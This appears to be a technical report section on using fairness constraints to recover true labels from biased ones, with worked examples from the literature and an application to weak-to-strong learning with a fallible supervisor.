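Zhao and Gordon's theorem sets a minimum on how often a constrained model must contradict its target labels, but it does not determine which is right when they disagree. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from American health care, where an algorithm used patients' health costs as a stand-in for health needs. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so at any given risk score Black patients were sicker on average. A model that fitted the cost data less well could have predicted need better.

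Several fairness researchers argue on these grounds that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from testing models on biased labels. If the same holds for weak labels, an error penalty that worsens the fit to those labels might make the student more accurate on the true ones.

### How a constraint can correct biased labels

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) derives when a fairness constraint leads a learner to recover the best classifier. The model has two groups, A and B, with the same true share of positives. The labels for A are correct, but the labeller marks some of B's true positives as negative. The learner sees only these labels and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them.

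Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 750 in group A and 250 in group B, and half of each group is qualified. The labeller marks 75 of the 125 qualified people in B as unqualified. An applicant's features show whether they are qualified, but not whether the labeller treated them unfairly.

| Classifier | Labels it contradicts | Applicants it gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects everyone in B, judges A correctly | 50 | 125 |
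| Judges everyone correctly | 75 | 0 |
| Rejects everyone | 425 | 500 |

Without a constraint, the learner rejects everyone in B because this fits the labels best. *Equal opportunity* requires the classifier to accept the same share of the people labelled as qualified in each group. Under this constraint, a learner that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, which contradicts 425 labels. The correct classifier now has the best fit. The constraint lowers agreement with the labels by 2.5 percentage points and raises accuracy on the truth by 12.5 points.

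In this simple version, the constraint works whenever 2rν is below 1, where r is group B's share of the applicants and ν is the share of its positives that the labeller reverses. Here 2rν is 0.3. If B made up 70% of the applicants and the labeller reversed 80% of its positives, 2rν would be 1.12, and the best-fitting classifier that satisfies the constraint would reject everyone. Blum and Stangl's full theorem also allows for missing data and for true labels that no classifier can predict perfectly. If B is at most a quarter of the population and fewer than a third of the true labels are unpredictable, the constraint recovers the best classifier unless the bias is total. The theorem assumes unlimited data.

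*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any set of candidate classifiers, if the most accurate classifier is fair and satisfies a robustness condition. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) notes that recovery applies only to the yes/no predictions. The recovered classifier may still give the wrong probabilities, which matters for a student whose fit loss and penalty both depend on its scores.

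### Experiments that score models on unbiased labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the idea by simulation, because real datasets rarely include a second, unbiased set of labels. They took records of criminal defendants, treated the recorded outcomes as the truth, and generated biased labels from them. They also selected the data so that the true outcomes were equally common in both groups. They trained ordinary and fairness-constrained classifiers on the biased labels, then tested them on both the biased and the true labels.

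Wick and colleagues found the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels. On the true labels, the fairer classifiers were also more accurate, and their lead grew with label bias. They then repeated the test on the original records, in which the true outcomes differ between the groups. The fairness constraint reduced accuracy there when label bias was small and improved it only when the bias was large. According to the review summary that NeurIPS published with the paper in 2019, the reviewers valued its ideas but found the experiments lacking.

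Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, treat the training labels as a distorted version of an unseen true labelling. They assume that the true labelling satisfies the fairness constraint and that the labeller tried to be accurate, so the biased labelling is the closest one to the truth that has a given amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

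For demographic parity between two groups, these assumptions imply that the true odds of a yes equal the biased odds multiplied by a constant for each group. If the constant is 3, an example with a 25% chance of a biased yes has biased odds of 1 to 3, so its true odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. A trainer can get the same effect by giving the group's yes labels three times the weight of its no labels. The constants are unknown, so the trainer trains a model, checks how often it predicts yes for each group, adjusts the weights and trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones over a slightly different mix of inputs.

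They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They picked 20% of the training images at random and labelled them "2", so about 28% of the training labels were 2 instead of the true 10%. The constraint required the model to answer "2" about 10% of the time.

| Training | Accuracy on the true test labels |
| --- | --- |
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Biased labels, no constraint | 88.18% |
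| Biased labels, outputs adjusted afterwards | 89.79% |
| Biased labels, constraint as a penalty | 94.05% |
| Biased labels, reweighted | 96.16% |

The penalty, the method closest to an error penalty, recovered 61% of the accuracy lost to the biased labels, and reweighting recovered 83%. The constraint fixes only how many images the model should label as 2s, and the model has to determine from the images which ones. The trainer also had to know the true rate of 10%, which the biased labels do not show.

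Jiang and Nachum tested reweighting for demographic parity on five standard fairness datasets, where they had only the recorded labels to measure error against. Error rose on all five; on the Adult census data, it went from 14.15% to 16.51%. If the recorded labels are biased, a prediction that corrects one would count as an error.

### The ABCFair experiment

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used a dataset with two real sets of labels instead of simulating labels. The dataset covers 856 school pupils, with 20 features each. One set of labels is people's predictions of how the pupils would do at school, and the other records how they actually did. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the predictions and tested them on both sets. The set-up resembles weak-to-strong learning with human supervisors, except that the models were small networks trained on tabular data.

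They compared ten fairness methods at a range of strengths, averaging the results over five random splits of the data. The protected variables were the pupils' sex and their parents' education. One method trains an adversary to predict these variables from the network's internal state, and adds a term that rewards the network for preserving its input.

When Defrance and colleagues scored the models against the human predictions, fairer models were less accurate, but when they scored them against the pupils' actual results, accuracy and fairness rose together. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the human predictions did worse on the actual results, so a trainer who chose a method by its fit to the human labels would have tended to choose a poor one. They caution that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small, and that the actual results probably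 still contain some bias.

The adversary in this experiment predicted sex and parental education, not the human mistakes. The experiment shows that a worse fit to human labels can come with better answers, but not that penalizing information about E would lead to better answers.

### What the constraint has to satisfy

In all of these successes, the truth at least approximately satisfied the constraint and the biased labels violated it. Enforcing the constraint excludes the correct answers if the truth violates it, and changes nothing if the biased labels already satisfy it.

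Blum and Stangl describe two ways a constraint can fail. First, the best classifier can violate the constraint on the biased data. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the correct classifier accepts 75 of the 200 people in B whom the labeller marked as unqualified, and none of the people so marked in A. *Equalized odds*, measured on these labels, requires these two acceptance rates to be equal, so it rules out the correct classifier. Second, a wrong classifier can also satisfy the constraint and fit the biased labels better than the correct one, as happens when group B is too large.

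The first failure can also arise from the choice of data. Suppose half of each group is qualified and the labels are all correct, but half of B's qualified applicants are missing from the records. The correct classifier then accepts a third of the B applicants on record and half of those in A, so it fails demographic parity. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if missing data biases the records against one group but not the other, even the exact true model shows a gap between the groups, unless the features are uninformative. In simulations by Wick and colleagues, classifiers that enforced parity on skewed training data overcompensated and lost accuracy, while a classifier that enforced it on a large unlabelled sample without the skew did not.

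Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, make the most general claim of this kind. They assume that the labels are correct but that one group's features are noisier. In their example, qualified people's exam scores are centred on 4 in both groups, while unqualified people's scores are centred on 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity forces both thresholds to 2, which raises the disadvantaged group's average error from 6.7% to 9.1%. If the scores of its unqualified members were also centred on 0, the best threshold for this group would also be 2, with an error of 2.3%. Dutta and colleagues prove that an ideal distribution like this always exists.

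That guarantee provides little evidence about any particular case, because it holds whether or not the ideal distribution describes the real world. Dutta and colleagues note that several ideal distributions may fit the same data. The analogous guarantee for weak labels is trivial, because for any student, some possible truth matches its answers exactly. A trainer needs a separate reason to think that the truth satisfies the constraint.

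In fairness work, that reason is usually a belief about people, for instance that talent is equally common in two groups. When the two groups are instead the examples the supervisor labelled correctly and the ones it mislabelled, the truth satisfies parity exactly when the supervisor errs equally often on true yeses and true noes, and the trainer has to measure whether it does. The reweighting method does not transfer either, because it requires the group of every training example, and a trainer who knew which examples were mislabelled would already know the truth.

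### The condition applied to weak labels

The lopsided supervisor, which mislabels 30% of true noes and 10% of true yeses, does not meet the condition. The truth carries 0.047 bits of information about E and the weak label only 0.018, so the penalty and the fit loss are both lower for the imitator.

Exchanging the roles of Y and W reverses which model has the lower penalty. In the resulting task, 60% of the true answers are yes, and the supervisor mislabels 12.5% of true noes and 25% of true yeses. The truth now carries 0.018 bits of information about the supervisor's errors, and the weak label carries 0.047. The penalty is therefore slightly lower for the truth-teller, but the fit loss is still 0.704 bits lower for the imitator, so the truth-teller has the lower total loss only when λ exceeds about 24. With the balanced supervisor, the penalty is the same for both.

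These comparisons leave out students that correct only some of the errors. Among students whose answers are independent of E, the one that contradicts the fewest weak labels contradicts only wrong ones. Its accuracy therefore exceeds the supervisor's by exactly the share of labels it contradicts. The next table gives this student's accuracy for four supervisors, each wrong on 20% of examples.

| Supervisor | Bits the truth reveals about E | Bits the weak label reveals about E | Labels the student contradicts | Student's accuracy |
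| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| Lopsided | 0.047 | 0.018 | 3.75% | 83.75% |
| Lopsided, roles exchanged | 0.018 | 0.047 | 6.25% | 86.25% |
| One true no in ten, 20% of each class wrong | 0 | 0.358 | 16% | 96% |

Even with the lopsided supervisor, then, an ideal student gains accuracy as it loses fit. The gain stops at 3.75 points because a student that corrected every error would violate parity. The last supervisor meets the condition fully, since the truth satisfies parity and the weak label violates it badly. The student still stops at 96%, because it can satisfy parity without correcting the remaining errors, and copying them fits the weak labels better. This is Blum and Stangl's other failure, in which a wrong classifier satisfies the constraint and fits the weak labels better than the correct one.

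The table also assumes that the student can detect the errors. If the lopsided supervisor's student has access only to the weak label, it can make its answers independent of E only by answering yes equally often whatever the weak label is. It then loses accuracy on the truth as well as fit to the weak labels.

### Supervisors that miss rare problems

Whether the penalty on answers favours the truth-teller or the imitator depends on which class contains most of the supervisor's errors. If most errors fall on examples whose true answer is the more common one among correctly labelled examples, the truth is less informative about E than the weak label is, so the penalty favours the truth-teller. If most fall on the other class, the penalty favours the imitator.

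Code review illustrates the unfavourable case. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 programs are dangerous, and a reviewer misses 800 of them and wrongly flags 90 safe ones. Most of the programs are safe, but most of the reviewer's errors are on dangerous ones.

- A student that tells the truth flags 800 of the 890 mislabelled programs (90%) and 200 of the 9,110 correctly labelled ones (2%). Its answers reveal 0.288 of the 0.433 bits of information about where the reviewer erred.
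- An imitator flags 90 of the mislabelled programs (10%) and the same 200 correctly labelled ones. Its answers reveal 0.009 bits.

The penalty here strongly favours copying the reviewer. A student can make its answers independent of the reviewer's errors with the least loss of fit by withdrawing about 70 of the 90 false alarms. Its fit then falls by 0.7 percentage points and its accuracy rises by the same amount, but it still misses all 800 dangerous programs that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer instead raised many false alarms and missed few dangerous programs, most of the errors would be on safe programs and the penalty would favour answering truthfully.

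### Choosing the checked examples

A trainer can make the truth satisfy the constraint by reweighting the checked examples, since their true labels are known. With the lopsided supervisor, the trainer could give true noes 80% of the weight in both the mislabelled and the correctly labelled group. On the weighted sample, the truth-teller labels 20% of each group yes. The imitator labels 80% of the errors and 20% of the rest yes, so the penalty now falls only on the imitator. The student that meets this constraint while contradicting the fewest weak labels corrects three quarters of the supervisor's wrong yeses, which raises accuracy from 80% to 91.25%, compared with 83.75% without the weights.

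The weights must also be uneven between the classes. With half the weight on each class, the imitator would predict yes for half of each group and would also pass. Putting all the weight on one class amounts to training the adversary only on true noes or only on true yeses, as in the method that uses one adversary per class.

A careless choice of examples to check can do the opposite. Suppose the supervisor is balanced, and people check every example it labels yes but only half of those it labels no, as they might if a yes is an alarm. In the checked sample, the weak label is yes for two thirds of the errors and two thirds of the correct cases, so the imitator still satisfies parity. The true label is yes for only a third of the errors but two thirds of the correct cases, so a student that predicts it violates parity. The penalty, previously neutral between the two students, now favours the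 imitator because of how people chose what to check. Favier and colleagues describe this selection effect.

### Why the fit loss cannot tell the cases apart

The fit loss depends only on the student's output and the weak label. A student that contradicts 10% of the weak labels could be 10 points more accurate than its supervisor if every contradiction is a correction, or 10 points less accurate if every one is a new mistake. A developer who sees only the weak labels observes the same fit loss in both cases.

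The distribution of the weak labels doesn't determine whether losing fit means losing accuracy either. The balanced supervisor and the lopsided one with its roles exchanged both label half of the examples yes and are wrong on 20%, but the ideal student that is uninformative about the errors gains nothing from the first and 6.25 points from the second. Even a developer who knows that the error rate is 20% can conclude only that between 30% and 70% of the true answers are yes.

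Favier and colleagues reach a similar result for fairness data. Using a small invented dataset of men's and women's degrees and outcomes, they assume that favourable outcomes are truly equally common for both sexes and that label bias explains the recorded difference. The data are then consistent with any true share of favourable outcomes between one third and two thirds. The paper concludes that nobody can determine which correction is right without prior information or assumptions. Data can sometimes rule out a particular combination of fairness assumption and bias, but they cannot confirm one.

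One useful piece of outside information is the true share of yeses, which Jiang and Nachum used in the MNIST test. Requiring the student to match that share never rules out the true answers, which match it by definition. With the lopsided supervisor, half of the true answers are yes but 60% of the weak labels are, so the student would have to change a tenth of all answers from yes to no. It would lose 10 points of accuracy if it changed only correct labels and gain 10 if it changed only wrong ones, far more than the 3.75 it gains by hiding the errors. The requirement would not help with the balanced supervisor, whose labels already have the right share.

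A developer can also check a sample of the examples where the student and the supervisor disagree, since only those affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on a share d of examples and the student is right in a share q of those, the student's gain is d(2q − 1). Suppose d is 10%, and the student is right in 80 of 100 checked disagreements. The estimated gain is 6 points, with a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way. The test needs few checked examples, but if the checkers make the same mistakes as the supervisor, they will side with the weak label where the student has corrected it, and a real gain can look like a loss.
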